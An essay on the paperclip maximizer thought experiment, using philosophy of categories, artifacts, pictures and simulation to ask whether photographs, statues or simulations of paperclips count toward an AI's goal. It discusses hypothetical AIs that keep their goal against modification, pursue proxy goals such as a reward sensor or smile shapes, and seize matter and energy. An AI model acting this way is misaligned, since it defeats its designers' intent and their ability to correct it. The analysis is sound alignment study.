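# Does a picture or simulation of a paperclip count as a paperclip? How an AI's goal settles what belongs to a category

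## The paperclip maximizer and the question of what it counts

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Writers on AI have used the example since 2003, mainly to argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent, pursue a goal that people find worthless, and do enormous harm without any malice. The paperclips are a placeholder in that argument, and most writers say little about what the word covers. But when a goal refers to a category of objects, something has to settle which objects belong to it. Whether a photograph, design drawing, scale model or simulation of a paperclip would count toward the machine's goal depends on how the goal got its content.

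Suppose a room holds five objects: a steel paperclip, a photograph of a paperclip, a computer file with the design of a paperclip, a running physics simulation of a paperclip, and a one-tonne statue of a paperclip. Someone asks a paperclip maximizer how many paperclips are in the room. Most English speakers would say one. One could argue for two by counting the statue, since it is a solid object of the right shape, or by counting the simulation instead, if a sufficiently detailed simulation of a paperclip is itself a paperclip. Five is hard to defend as a reading of the English word, though a programmer could write a goal that returns five. A goal that counts only clip-shaped molecules would return zero. The answer depends on the machine's goal, which the phrase "paperclip maximizer" doesn't fully specify.

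An instance is a particular thing that belongs to a category and so counts toward a goal stated in terms of that category. The extension of a category or goal is the set of all actual and possible things that it includes. The photograph, the file, the simulation and the statue are proxy objects, things that stand in for an instance. Calling them proxy objects leaves open whether they count as paperclips, since something that stands in for a paperclip could also be one.

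### The origin of the example and its later versions

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) first used paperclips to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) could have an arbitrary goal as its only one, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he described how this could happen by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom's argument did not require a definition of a paperclip, and he did not give one.

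The story then changed on LessWrong, a web forum much concerned with AI risk, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In September 2020, LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* described a machine that valued the number of paperclips in the universe. By April 2023, the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* had much the same text, but the machine now valued paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. A historical note in the entry explains why. Many readers had thought the story was about an AI told to make paperclips, and had drawn a lesson about outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the correct goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and prominent writer on LessWrong, has since said that the intended lesson was about inner alignment. In his account, the humans gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes converged on one that looks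 completely arbitrary from outside.

Who misread whom is less clear than the note suggests. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that its editors credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and finally to a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky did write about paperclips on that list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, but conference papers take months to appear, so the dates are weak evidence of who had the idea first. Bostrom's text does show that the version involving a programmers' mistake existed in 2003. That version, which is still in circulation, may misread Yudkowsky, but it represents Bostrom accurately. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, imagines paperclip-making machines that wonder whether there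 is accessible iron beyond the solar system and whether they could fuse lighter elements into iron. His machines evidently count only iron clips, which excludes photographs and simulations, though he never says so explicitly.

"Paperclip" also has an even looser use, in which it no longer means a piece of stationery. A companion entry to *Paperclip maximizer* on Arbital, an older site for explaining such ideas, defines a "paperclip" as a configuration of matter that people would see as worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective. A reader comments on the page that predicting an AI will become a paperclip maximizer therefore means predicting a world as worthless to humans as one full of paperclips, whatever the AI is in fact maximizing.

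In Bostrom's version, somebody specified a goal, so we can ask whether the machine's count matches what that person had in mind. The squiggle version has no such specification, because the people who built the machine wanted something else, and the squiggles resemble paperclips only in the eyes of an observer. The machine's goal still determines which things count. A picture of a squiggle either raises its score or doesn't, and we can only find out which by examining the machine.

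### What the utility function takes for granted

The fullest statement of the goal is in LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, which repeats Arbital's definition. It gives the machine a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, and the machine tries to make that number large. The function is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols:

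U = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and dᵢ is the number of seconds the i-th paperclip lasts. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected value of U. Because U is linear, ten paperclips that last one second each are worth as much as one that lasts ten seconds.

LessWrong's function is more precise than "as many paperclips as possible". If somebody melts down a clip one minute after the machine makes it, that clip still counts as much as any other on a literal reading of Bostrom's phrase, which was about manufacturing. Under LessWrong's function, it contributes only sixty clip-seconds. An earlier wording in the Alignment Forum entry has the agent maximize the paperclips "in its collection", and adds that a machine of roughly human ability might earn money to buy them. This is a different goal again, because buying a clip adds to the agent's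 collection without adding to the number of clips in the universe, and a stranger's clip is worth nothing to the agent until the agent acquires it.

These formulations all assume a rule for what n counts, but none specifies it. To compute U for the room over the next hour, one must already know which of the five objects are paperclips. If only the steel clip is one, U is 3,600 clip-seconds. If the statue counts as well, U is 7,200, and if everything does, 18,000. Even the last figure assumes that the simulated clip's duration is measured in real time. If the computer simulates a year of rusting in that hour, the clip's contribution could be 3,600 seconds or about 31.5 million. A backup copy of the design file would also raise the question of whether the file and its copy are one paperclip or two.

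The rule for what counts as a paperclip also determines what the machine does. Suppose a button in the room destroys the steel clip and prints ten more photographs. If only the steel clip counts, pressing the button takes the total from one to zero. If all five objects count, it takes the total from five to fourteen. The core premise of the LessWrong entry is that the machine always prefers whichever of two actions it expects to lead to more paperclips. A maximizer that counts all five objects therefore presses the button, while one that counts only the steel clip leaves it alone, and both satisfy the definition. According to the entry, the key ideas don't change if the agent is a bounded maximizer, with limited powers of calculation. Those limits make its estimates rougher, but it still needs a rule for what counts.

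An agent applies its counting rule to the room as represented in its world model, which is its internal account of what exists and how it changes. The rule can test for steel and for length if the model lists objects with their materials and dimensions, but it can't test for steel if the model contains only the pixels of a camera image. Whoever writes a counting rule therefore relies on the agent's world model to represent the properties the rule refers to.

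Reward is different from utility, though the two are easily confused. In machine learning, reward is a number that a training process gives a system for what it has just done, and training adjusts the system so that it tends to get more. Suppose a factory rewards a robot whenever a sensor registers a clip on a tray. After training, the robot may have a goal about clips, a goal about the sensor, or nothing well defined enough to call a goal. If every clip in training tripped the sensor and nothing else did, the rewards are equally consistent with the first two possibilities. This is how a machine could come to maximize squiggles that nobody asked for, and why we can't infer what a trained system counts from what its trainers rewarded.

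### What the designers meant and what the machine counts

The room therefore raises the questions of what the designers meant by "paperclip" and what counts as a paperclip under the machine's goal, regardless of what they meant. Evidence about the designers' meaning includes what they wanted clips for, how they use the word, and what they would say if someone showed them the statue. For the machine's goal, we can examine its code or internal workings and the choices it makes when given buttons like the one above.

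The answers can differ even if the machine misunderstands nothing. The Alignment Forum entry describes an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, which its makers chose as a stand-in for human happiness. Such a machine might reconfigure every human face into a smile or, in an image the entry takes from Yudkowsky, tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The makers meant smiles on contented people, but under the goal they installed, anything with the right shape counts. A capable enough machine could know this, and could accurately describe what its makers had hoped for, without that knowledge changing its score. For the same reason, the number a paperclip maximizer reports aloud is weak evidence of what it counts, since it may answer "one" because that is correct English and then press the button.

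Bostrom saw a way to reconcile the two answers. He suggested that designers need not always define a goal in detail, since they could enlist the superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the risk from clumsy wording or their own confusion. A machine that really had this goal would investigate whether its designers meant to include each of the five objects. But the designers would then have to give the machine a goal that correctly identifies their intentions, and what counts as their intentions is also disputed. They may also have no intention that covers a particular case. A stationery firm that asks for paperclips has probably never formed a view about simulated ones, and what it would say on reflection could depend on who asks and how.

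### The objection that the machine has no puzzle to solve

Some commenters on the thought experiment think the vagueness is only in the onlooker's language, so the machine itself faces no philosophical problem. They point out that "maximize paperclips" loosely describes many different goals, and that any particular machine fitting the description has one specific goal. An autopilot, for example, flies the path its program computes and doesn't need to wonder whether the "optimal" path is the one that saves fuel or the one that saves time.

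This is right for a finished utility function. Suppose the function counts pieces of steel wire between two and six centimetres long with three bends in them. Applied to the room, it returns one, and there is no further fact about true paperclips for the machine to consult. The machine would also have no reason to redefine "paperclip" to include photographs, even though a high score would then be easier to reach. As Bostrom argues, an agent evaluates its options, including changing its goal, by the goal it holds at the time. Under the present function, a room of photographs scores zero, and a successor that counted photographs would waste steel and effort on them. The same conclusion appears on LessWrong, which describes a self-modifying paperclip maximizer as keeping its utility function because it expects a replacement to lead to fewer paperclips.

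The objection is also right that the familiar warning holds however vaguely "paperclip" is defined. A maximizer of steel clips and a maximizer of simulated clips would both seek as much matter and energy as they could get, and the difference between them would matter little to the people in their way.

Still, the autopilot doesn't have to resolve the choice between fuel and time because its engineers did so before it flew. The engineers of a paperclip maximizer may never have thought of some cases, such as simulated paperclips. A program that returns a number for every input will return one for a simulated paperclip too, whether or not anyone chose that number. The machine's goal can therefore be perfectly definite and still differ from the one its designers wanted.

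The other gap is the assumption that the agent's goal is "finished". Bostrom's argument for stable goals requires the agent to have a definite, declarative goal structure with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubts that humans meet this condition. A machine might not meet it either. For example, its rule might test for alloy and length, while its world model represents the simulation as a process on a chip, with no alloy or length of its own. The program might return zero or stop with an error, and if it returns zero, somebody has excluded simulated clips by default. An agent that receives its goal as an English sentence has to build a rule before it can apply one, and a complete goal can become incomplete when the agent's model of the world changes.

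In such a case, the agent's existing goal can't settle whether simulated paperclips count. A version of the agent that ignored simulations would make more steel clips, which undisputedly count. But that favors the narrow reading only if simulated clips are worth nothing, and the agent's goal doesn't determine whether they are.

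## What makes an object a paperclip, and what makes it one paperclip

To count the paperclips in a room, you have to know which things are paperclips and whether two sightings are of the same paperclip or different ones. Philosophers treat these as separate questions. A criterion of application is a rule for deciding whether a thing belongs to a category. A criterion of identity is a rule for deciding whether we have the same instance again or a second one.

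The distinction owes most to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out in 1884 that the same thing can count as one deck of cards or as fifty-two cards, so nobody can answer "how many?" without knowing how many of what (Freund and Grandy, 2025, *Sortals*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Words such as "red" and "heavy" only apply to a thing or fail to, while "dog" and "electron" also come with ways of telling whether this is the same dog or the same electron. *Sortals, Identity, and Modality* traces this contrast to Frege. Philosophers call words like "dog" sortals, and "paperclip" seems to be one too.

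The American philosopher W. V. Quine turned the demand into a slogan, "no entity without identity". We have no business talking about things of some kind, he thought, unless we can say when we have one of them and when we have two. In a form that E. J. Lowe and others use, a criterion of identity for a kind K looks like this:

For any x and y that are both K, x = y if and only if R(x, y).

A criterion of identity for a kind of thing specifies the relation R that holds between x and y exactly when they are the same thing of that kind. For sets, R is having exactly the same members, which Freund and Grandy think may be the only clear and uncontroversial example of such a criterion. Nobody seems to have specified R for paperclips.

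The formula applies only to things we already know to be Ks, so it can't replace a criterion of application. The utility function on LessWrong, which adds up the seconds each paperclip lasts, relies on both. The criterion of application determines which objects enter the sum, and the formula determines how many terms they contribute. A machine that could only tell paperclip from non-paperclip, as we tell red from not red, could establish that there was some paperclip on the desk but couldn't count the paperclips.

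### Shape and material

The most direct criterion of application is a description of the object. In an online exchange about how hard it would be to specify a paperclip for an AI, one commenter guessed that a shape to copy would take about a hundred bytes. Another asked what language those bytes would be in, since shape and molecular composition are not fundamental attributes of the universe that an AI would already have terms for. Someone then described a paperclip in English as a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, made of 99.8% iron and 0.2% carbon. The stretches from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm are bent into half-circles, all in the same direction, so that the wire forms an inward spiral.

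The recipe is more than three hundred characters long, but following it doesn't produce a usable paperclip. Each of the three half-circles uses 0.5 cm of wire, so they all have the same diameter, about 0.32 cm. Two equal half-turns in the same direction bring the wire back to the line it started on, and because only 0.25 cm of straight wire separates them, the wire runs into its own first leg. An inward spiral needs each turn to be tighter than the one before. The closest a machine could get is a narrow coil with the turns stacked on top of one another, which is no use as a paperclip. Human readers will probably miss the error because they read the numbers with a picture of a paperclip already in mind.

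An engineer could easily correct the radii, so the slip doesn't refute the approach. Its main advantage is that a machine can check shape and material by measurement, without knowing the object's history or anyone's intentions. But even a corrected recipe would exclude clips that any stationer would accept, such as plastic or zinc-coated steel ones. It would also count a steel earring as a paperclip if it happened to have the right dimensions.

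### Function

Perhaps the earring fails because holding paper together isn't what it is for. People describe many artifacts by what they are for, and *Produced to Use* gives "paperclip" as an example, along with "screwdriver" and "computer". Some philosophers go further and hold that an artifact's function makes it what it is. In *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, Juvshik rejects this view, which he formulates as the claim that for every kind of artifact, necessarily, there is some function that all and only its members have. He considers the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker a leading defender of the view, since she holds that an artifact has its proper function essentially.

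An object's proper function is what it is for, which can differ from what it can do. A car can crush oranges for juice, in Juvshik's example, but cars are not for that. He reports that nearly everyone who accepts function essentialism adopts some version of Ruth Millikan's account, on which an object's function depends on its history. Factories keep producing paperclips because earlier ones held sheets of paper together, so holding sheets together is the proper function of the next one off the line. A clip too bent to grip anything still has this function but malfunctions. The first paperclip had no predecessors, so Millikan's theory gives it a derived proper function, which comes from what its inventor intended it to do.

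But staples and binder clips also hold sheets together. One can narrow the function to holding a few sheets, removably, without piercing them, by the springiness of a bent wire, but the last clause describes shape and material. Juvshik himself notes that stating an artifact's function often means saying how it does its job. Crawford Elder, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, instead defines a "copied kind" by the combination of a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function and a historically proper placement. His rule would exclude both the binder clip and the earring. He acknowledges that neckties don't count as a copied kind either, because they don't appear to have a proper function.

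If function settled membership, people's judgments should follow it closely. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested this with twelve everyday categories. They first asked volunteers to describe each category's function in enough detail to distinguish it from similar categories, and checked with other volunteers that the descriptions brought the right object to mind. They then gave 40 people descriptions of objects that had the right function but either normal or strange physical features. The strange sweater, for example, was worn over a shirt for warmth, but it was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Participants rated membership from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". The normal objects averaged 6.58 and the strange ones 4.35. Five of the twelve strange objects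 fell below the midpoint despite having the right function.

The second experiment reversed the design. Another 56 people read about objects that looked normal but whose function was standard, related, bizarre, or explicitly incompatible with the usual one. For example, a wedge-shaped vessel with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides might carry people, hold dangerous criminals offshore, shelter marine animals, or collect sterile samples with nobody allowed on board. Average ratings fell from 6.54 for standard functions to 5.17 for related, 4.67 for bizarre and 4.14 for incompatible ones. Seven of the twelve objects with incompatible functions were still rated above the midpoint.

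Malt and Johnson concluded that the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary for membership. The case against necessity is weaker, because the sampling vessel's average rating of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide" and could hide a split between people who were sure it was a boat and people who were sure it wasn't. One could also object that the functions were defined too narrowly, since a boat is for carrying anything over water. Malt and Johnson answer that rafts and life preservers would then count as boats too. The steady decline in the ratings still suggests that function matters a good deal. If people judge paperclips as they judge boats, they would hesitate to call a clip that couldn't hold paper a paperclip, but they wouldn't flatly reject it.

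Children give function some weight too. In *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions* (2000), 112 two-year-olds learned names for unfamiliar objects and extended those names to new objects with the same function, even when they had to discover the function themselves. The objects' functions depended in simple ways on their visible structure, which may matter. *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000) found that four-year-olds were more likely to name by function when the function plausibly explained how the object was built, and when they answered slowly. So at least in children, the choice between shape and function depends partly on the object and on how long they think about it.

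### What the maker intended

Malt and Johnson also mention an earlier experiment in which Lance Rips described something that looked like an umbrella and told people that its manufacturer had made it for use as a lampshade. People tended to classify it as a lampshade. The description gave them both the object's function and its maker's intention, so the result supports each equally well as the basis for classification, though it is usually taken to support function.

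The psychologist Paul Bloom holds that a chair is a chair because somebody meant to make a chair. But his own example of a person who pushes some dirt into a little pile and claims to have made a chair shows that intention isn't enough. For the philosopher Amie Thomasson, something belongs to an artifact kind only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a thing of that kind. The maker must also have a substantive idea of what such things are like, and that idea must largely match the one held by some earlier group of makers, if there were any. The pile of dirt isn't a chair on her view because it has none of the features that chair makers aim for.

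Thomasson's condition is attractive for stop signs. Baker imagines a cosmic ray that strikes scrap metal and turns it red with white lettering, and she denies that the result is a stop sign. The same verdict seems harsh for paperclips. Suppose a jammed machine in a wire factory produces a scrap with the exact shape of a paperclip. Nobody intended it, so by Thomasson's condition it isn't a paperclip, but a stationer who found it would probably put it in the box with the others.

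If the designers of a paperclip maximizer wrote Thomasson's rule into its goal, the machine's own products would count only if it had roughly the same concept of a paperclip as human makers. If its concept of a paperclip was a curl of a few atoms, none of the curls it made would count. The rule would tie the machine to the human concept more tightly than a recipe does, but only if the machine has intentions in the relevant sense. Its designers would also need some way to check those intentions.

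### Similarity to typical paperclips

Each of these criteria states a condition that every paperclip is supposed to meet, but there may be no such condition. Another approach is to count an object as a member of a category if it is similar enough to typical members. Hampton and colleagues, who are psychologists, review evidence that a designer's intention can make something a chair, including work by Susan Gelman and Bloom, along with evidence that people also consider appearance. If people judge similarity by both visible features and deeper ones such as purpose, we would expect intermediate ratings like those for the rubber sweater.

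In the online exchange about specifying a paperclip, another commenter proposed automating the specification. Given a million paperclips from different manufacturers, a program would find the 10,000 most similar to each other. An object x would then count as a paperclip if the set had members s and t such that x is more similar to s than t is on every dimension the program analyzes. The commenter claimed that this needed no human values and that the AI could be left to find strange dimensions of its own.

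The choice of those dimensions can make the test give wrong results. If one of them is the date of manufacture and the set spans twenty years of production, nothing made more than twenty years after the newest clip in the set can pass, because it will be further from every member than any two members are from each other. A maximizer with this rule would eventually stop making paperclips. If the only dimensions concern the outline seen from above, a life-size photograph has a good chance of passing. The 10,000 most similar clips might also all come from one production line, and then most of the million would fail the test they were collected to define. Picking out the million also requires a criterion, which the proposal relies on manufacturers to have applied already.

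### Whether a narrow definition is good enough

A critic objected to the clustering proposal by replacing "paperclips" with "people". A definition built from the 10,000 most similar people in a sample of a million would leave out many people. The commenter replied that he wanted only a subset that was easy to define and that we would still call paperclips, so he didn't regard false negatives (real paperclips that the rule leaves out) as a loss. The version for people didn't bother him either, as long as nobody used it to show that someone was not a person.

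Another participant raised harder cases. A staple is shaped metal that holds sheets together. A one-pound figurine of a paperclip might serve as a paperweight, which also keeps papers together in a way. A computer directory groups documents, so it might be a virtual paperclip, and perhaps more of one if its designers had chosen the metaphor of a clip instead of a folder. The participant argued that we think paperclips are easy to define because few of the differences between candidates matter to us and because we expect it to be obvious which ones do. That expectation depends on human values.

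This seems right about writing the definition, since a programmer can't learn from the steel itself that size matters and color doesn't. But "human values" is too broad a term for what she needs, which is mostly knowledge of how people use paperclips. She could learn that from a stationer without answering any ethical questions.

The defence of narrow definitions is also partly right. If the designers would accept everything the rule counts as a paperclip, a maximizer that follows it will make acceptable paperclips. It may scrap a drawer of nonstandard steel clips for their metal, but the designers are unlikely to mind, since they get standard ones in return. Narrowness alone doesn't guarantee acceptable paperclips, because the wire recipe is extremely narrow and the coil that comes closest to satisfying it is not a paperclip.

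The commenter could accept false negatives because nobody is harmed when a paperclip goes uncounted, but this defence fails for persons. A human can use a rule only to confirm that someone is a person, and suspend judgment about everyone who doesn't pass. A maximizer can't do this, because whatever the rule fails to count adds nothing to its utility function's total. It therefore treats a person the rule missed exactly as it treats a nonstandard paperclip.

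### Counting clips that are cut, joined or melted

We can count physical objects for ordinary purposes without a full criterion of identity. Freund and Grandy observe that it is usually enough to count things in the same place at the same time as one, and things in entirely separate places as two. They add that this rule doesn't cover objects that partly overlap, or identity over time.

Suppose somebody cuts a steel clip in half. The halves are in separate places, so if they are paperclips, there are two. Neither half is a paperclip according to the recipe. A defender of Millikan could appeal to proper function and say that the clip has broken and that a malfunctioning clip is still a clip, but it is hard to say which half it would be. There is also no obvious point at which cutting destroys a clip. It survives losing a millimetre of wire but not nine centimetres. English speakers don't need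 an exact boundary, but a program that returns a whole number for every input needs one.

Two clips welded together at a point raise the opposite difficulty. Most people would still count two, but a rule that counts connected pieces of wire with three bends would give zero, because the welded piece has six. The philosopher David Wiggins describes a harder case. The Pope's crown is made of crowns, so when the Pope is wearing it, there is no definite answer to how many crowns are on his head. Similarly, if someone linked fifty clips into the outline of a large clip that holds a stack of posters together, the count could be one, fifty or fifty-one. Wiggins concluded that a concept can let us identify the same crown again without giving us a definite way to count crowns.

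Suppose somebody melts a clip and recasts the steel as another clip. Peter Geach discussed a similar case, in which bronze is made into one statue and then a different one. He held that identity is relative to a kind of thing, so the later statue is the same bronze as the earlier one but a different statue. Quine and others replied that there is only one relation of identity. On a common version of this reply, the bronze is never identical with either statue but constitutes each for a while. Both sides agree that there are two statues, and by the same reasoning the recast clip is a new clip.

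For LessWrong's maximizer, surprisingly, this makes no difference. Let N(t) be the number of paperclips that exist at time t. Each clip adds one to N(t) for exactly as long as it lasts, so

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = ∫ N(t) dt

and the right-hand side never requires us to know whether the clip on the desk at noon is the one that was there in the morning. A clip that lasts an hour before melting and an hour after recasting contributes 7,200 clip-seconds, whether we call it one clip or two. This maximizer needs a way to count clips at a moment and can do without a way to follow them through time.

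The machine in Bostrom's story, by contrast, has the goal of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. If every recast clip is new, it can melt and recast the same piece of wire once a minute and count 1,440 paperclips a day, while its owners never have more than one to use. Its designers would have to decide whether a clip recast from the same steel counts as another paperclip.

Counting paperclips is difficult even at a single moment, because of a puzzle that Peter Unger published in 1980 as the problem of the many. Suppose a hundred atoms on the surface of a clip are so loosely attached that nothing settles whether they are part of it. The rest of the clip together with any selection of those atoms has the right shape and material to be a paperclip, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. In Unger's view, we must accept either an enormous number of objects where we thought there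 was one, or none at all. David Lewis answered that the candidates overlap almost completely, so we ordinarily count them as one.

A programmer could adopt Lewis's answer by forbidding the machine to count two instances that share almost all of their parts. Without this rule, if the machine's world model listed atoms and every collection of them, each additional loose atom would double the number of collections that count as paperclips. A single clip with 101 loose atoms would then count as much as two separate clips with 100 each, so the machine would do better to roughen the surface of its wire than to make more clips. If the world model lists only whole objects, the machine doesn't face this problem, because the model's designer has already solved it.

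### The four criteria in the opening room

People might well point at the statue in the opening room and say "that's a paperclip". Bloom and Markson, in *Intention and analogy in children's naming of pictorial representations*, start from the fact that children will call a statue of a clothespin "a clothespin". Children may do this because the shape is right, or because they extend an object's name to any representation of it. If they are extending the name, what they say doesn't show that they would count the statue as a clothespin. The same caution applies to adults who call the statue in the room a paperclip.

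The table uses a corrected wire recipe as the standard for shape and material, and defines the proper function as holding sheets of paper together. The statue's entries are based on the assumption that its maker wanted a sculpture. The wire in the recipe weighs about 0.6 grams, so the one-tonne statue is far from typical by weight, at more than 1.5 million times as heavy. The uncertain entries for the simulation depend on whether a simulated paperclip can be a real one, which is the subject of the next section.

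| Object | Shape and material | Proper function | Maker's intention | Similarity to typical clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel paperclip | Counts | Counts, even if too bent to grip | Counts, if somebody meant to make a paperclip | Counts |
| Photograph | Doesn't count: flat paper | Doesn't count: its function is to show a clip | Doesn't count: the photographer meant to make a picture | Close in outline, far off in thickness and material |
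| Design file | Doesn't count: no wire | Doesn't count: its function is to store a design | Doesn't count: the designer meant to make a plan | Far off on nearly every dimension |
| Running simulation | Doesn't count, if the rule requires actual steel | Uncertain: it holds only simulated sheets | Uncertain: depends on what the programmer meant to make, and whether that could succeed | Depends on whether simulated size and weight are among the dimensions |
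| One-tonne statue | Doesn't count: wrong size | Doesn't count: its function is display | Doesn't count: the sculptor meant to make a statue | Close in shape, far off in size and weight |

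## Whether a picture or a simulation is an instance of what it represents

The photograph in the opening room fails most of the tests for being a paperclip. Unlike a blank sheet of paper, though, it depicts one. It would count as a paperclip only if depicting one made up for the tests it fails.

On the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's account of depiction, depicting a paperclip doesn't make a picture a paperclip. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he argued that depiction is fundamentally a kind of denotation, the relation that a name has to its bearer. He rejected the common view that a picture depicts whatever it looks like, because resemblance works in both directions, whereas a paperclip doesn't depict its photograph. Two clips from the same box also resemble each other more than a photograph resembles either of them, yet neither is a picture of the other.

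If Goodman is right, picturing a paperclip no more makes something a paperclip than naming one does. A photograph denotes the particular clip that was in front of the camera, while a drawing in a stationery catalogue denotes every clip of the model it shows. A drawing of an imaginary clip denotes nothing. Goodman called a picture of a unicorn a "unicorn-picture" because the label classifies the picture without implying that unicorns exist. "Paperclip-picture" would work in the same way, and a program that searched an inventory for labels containing "paperclip" would pick up such pictures only because their label happens to contain those letters.

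A representation can still be an instance of what it represents. The word "word" is a word, and a photograph of a photograph is a photograph. If a shop glues a steel paperclip to the lid of a box to show what is inside, that clip represents the ones in the box and is also a paperclip itself. A programmer who wants to exclude pictures therefore shouldn't exclude everything that represents a paperclip, because that would also exclude the clip on the lid.

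René Magritte's painting *The Treachery of Images* (1929) shows a pipe above the French words for "This is not a pipe". Magritte defended the caption by pointing out that nobody could fill the painted pipe with tobacco, a defense that defines pipes by their function. The caption is puzzling because "this" could refer to the canvas or to the pipe it shows, and the caption is true only of the canvas. As with the statue, someone who calls the photograph "a paperclip" may only be identifying what it shows.

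Very young children seem to treat pictured objects as real ones. DeLoache and colleagues (1998), in *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, report that nine-month-olds felt pictured objects and even tried to pick them up off the page, although babies of this age can tell pictures from real objects. Babies in the United States and the Ivory Coast behaved the same way. By 19 months, children mostly pointed at the pictures instead.

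Later experiments suggest that the confusion is smaller. In *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012) showed nine-month-olds realistic photographs, colored outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. The infants mostly rubbed or patted all of them. They grasped at the photographs more than at the other pages, but only 24% of the infants grasped exclusively at the photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers put objects and photographs under glass so that both felt the same, and the infants grasped significantly more at the objects than at the photographs.

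We can't easily tell what an infant believes when it grasps at a photograph, because it may be reaching to find out what the photograph is. The same caution applies to a machine. A robot that picks up a photograph of a paperclip and drops it after feeling flat paper has made a mistake about the photograph. If the robot keeps the photograph after learning what it is, its goal probably counts photographs of paperclips as paperclips.

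### Why people call a stone lion a lion

Adults know that the stone animal outside a library isn't an animal, and they call it a lion anyway. The linguist Barbara Partee explains how they can do this without changing what "lion" ordinarily means. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, starts from a standard classification of adjectives. A skillful surgeon is always a surgeon, so "skillful" picks out a subset of the things to which the noun applies. Linguists have traditionally put "fake" and "counterfeit" in a different class, the privative adjectives, which exclude everything to which the noun applies:

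skillful N ⊆ N

counterfeit N ∩ N = ∅

On this analysis, no fake gun is a gun. But then "Is that gun real or fake?" would be an odd question, because calling the thing a gun would already have answered it, and "real" would always be redundant in "real gun". Partee proposes that when listeners hear "fake" or "real", they temporarily take "gun" to cover both real guns and imitations. "Fake" then picks out a subset of this larger group, as an ordinary adjective would.

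Partee describes two habits of interpretation that lead listeners to stretch a noun's meaning. Listeners normally settle what the noun covers before they fit the adjective to it. They also try to read a phrase so that it applies to some things and not to others. "Stone lion" would apply to nothing if "lion" covered only animals, so the second habit overrides the first and listeners let "lion" include representations of lions. The shift is so easy that people hardly notice it. A parent with a picture book asks a child "Where's the doggy?" and presumably never "Where's the picture of the doggy?"

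Some of her evidence comes from Polish, in which speakers can separate an adjective from its noun and put them at opposite ends of the sentence. They can do this with the words for "large", "skillful" and "counterfeit", but not with those for "alleged" or "potential". Supposedly privative adjectives such as "counterfeit" therefore behave like ordinary ones. Partee adds that another linguist considers the Polish facts less clear-cut, so the argument depends more on the English question about the gun.

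Other linguists reject the stretching. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, argues that a fake P isn't a P, but somebody intended it to resemble one. This definition also works when "fake" is repeated, so a real gun disguised as a fake one could be a fake fake gun. Del Pinal, in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, proposes that one component of a noun's meaning determines what the noun applies to, and that phrases such as "fake gun" draw on the other components.

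Their disagreement makes little difference to the instruction "make paperclips", which has no adjective. Partee observes that if someone asks how many guns the law allows each person to own, everybody assumes they mean real guns. By the same reasoning, a designer who just asks for paperclips isn't asking for statues of them. Context can still widen or narrow the noun without any adjective. Partee notes that "How many poets are there in Amherst?" is normally about living poets, while "How many poets are buried in Amherst?" is about dead ones. Likewise, an owner who tells the machine to move the paperclip to the left of the page means a picture of one, but a machine that concluded from this that pictures count toward its goal would misunderstand how people use nouns.

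### Simulated fires and what they burn

A photograph of a paperclip doesn't do anything, but in the running simulation in the room, the inner loop bends when a simulated finger pulls it and then springs back. In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle argued that activity of this kind doesn't amount to the real thing. He was disputing the claim that a computer could understand language simply by running the right program. He wrote that nobody supposes a simulated fire will burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm will leave us wet, so he saw no reason to think that simulated understanding understands anything.

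A simulation of a burning town stores numbers for the temperature and remaining fuel at each point, and updates them with equations that describe how fires spread. The simulated temperature of a house may reach 800 degrees while the chip that stores that number stays at 60. The computer gives off some heat, but it would give off about as much if it were simulating a glacier.

A common reply to Searle is that, within the simulation, the fire does burn the houses and the rain does wet anyone caught in it. This is true, but Searle could accept it and still deny that simulated burning is burning, which is as much in dispute as whether a simulated fire is a fire. A novel can also describe a fire that burns houses, and nobody concludes from this that the novel contains a fire.

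The reply succeeds only if simulating some activities amounts to doing them, and addition seems to be one such activity. A computer that simulates a clerk adding 7 and 5 arrives at 12, and it is hard to say what this lacks that real addition has. Searle himself granted that his desk adding machine could calculate, though not that it understood anything. So we need to know why simulated addition is addition when simulated burning isn't burning.

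In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of X is an X only if being an X is an organizational invariant. An organizational invariant is a property shared by all systems with the same causal organization, which is the pattern of how their parts affect one another, whatever the parts consist of. For example, Chalmers's desktop computer could implement the same computation as a stomach without digesting anything. The stomach's activity must therefore count as digestion because of something other than its causal organization.

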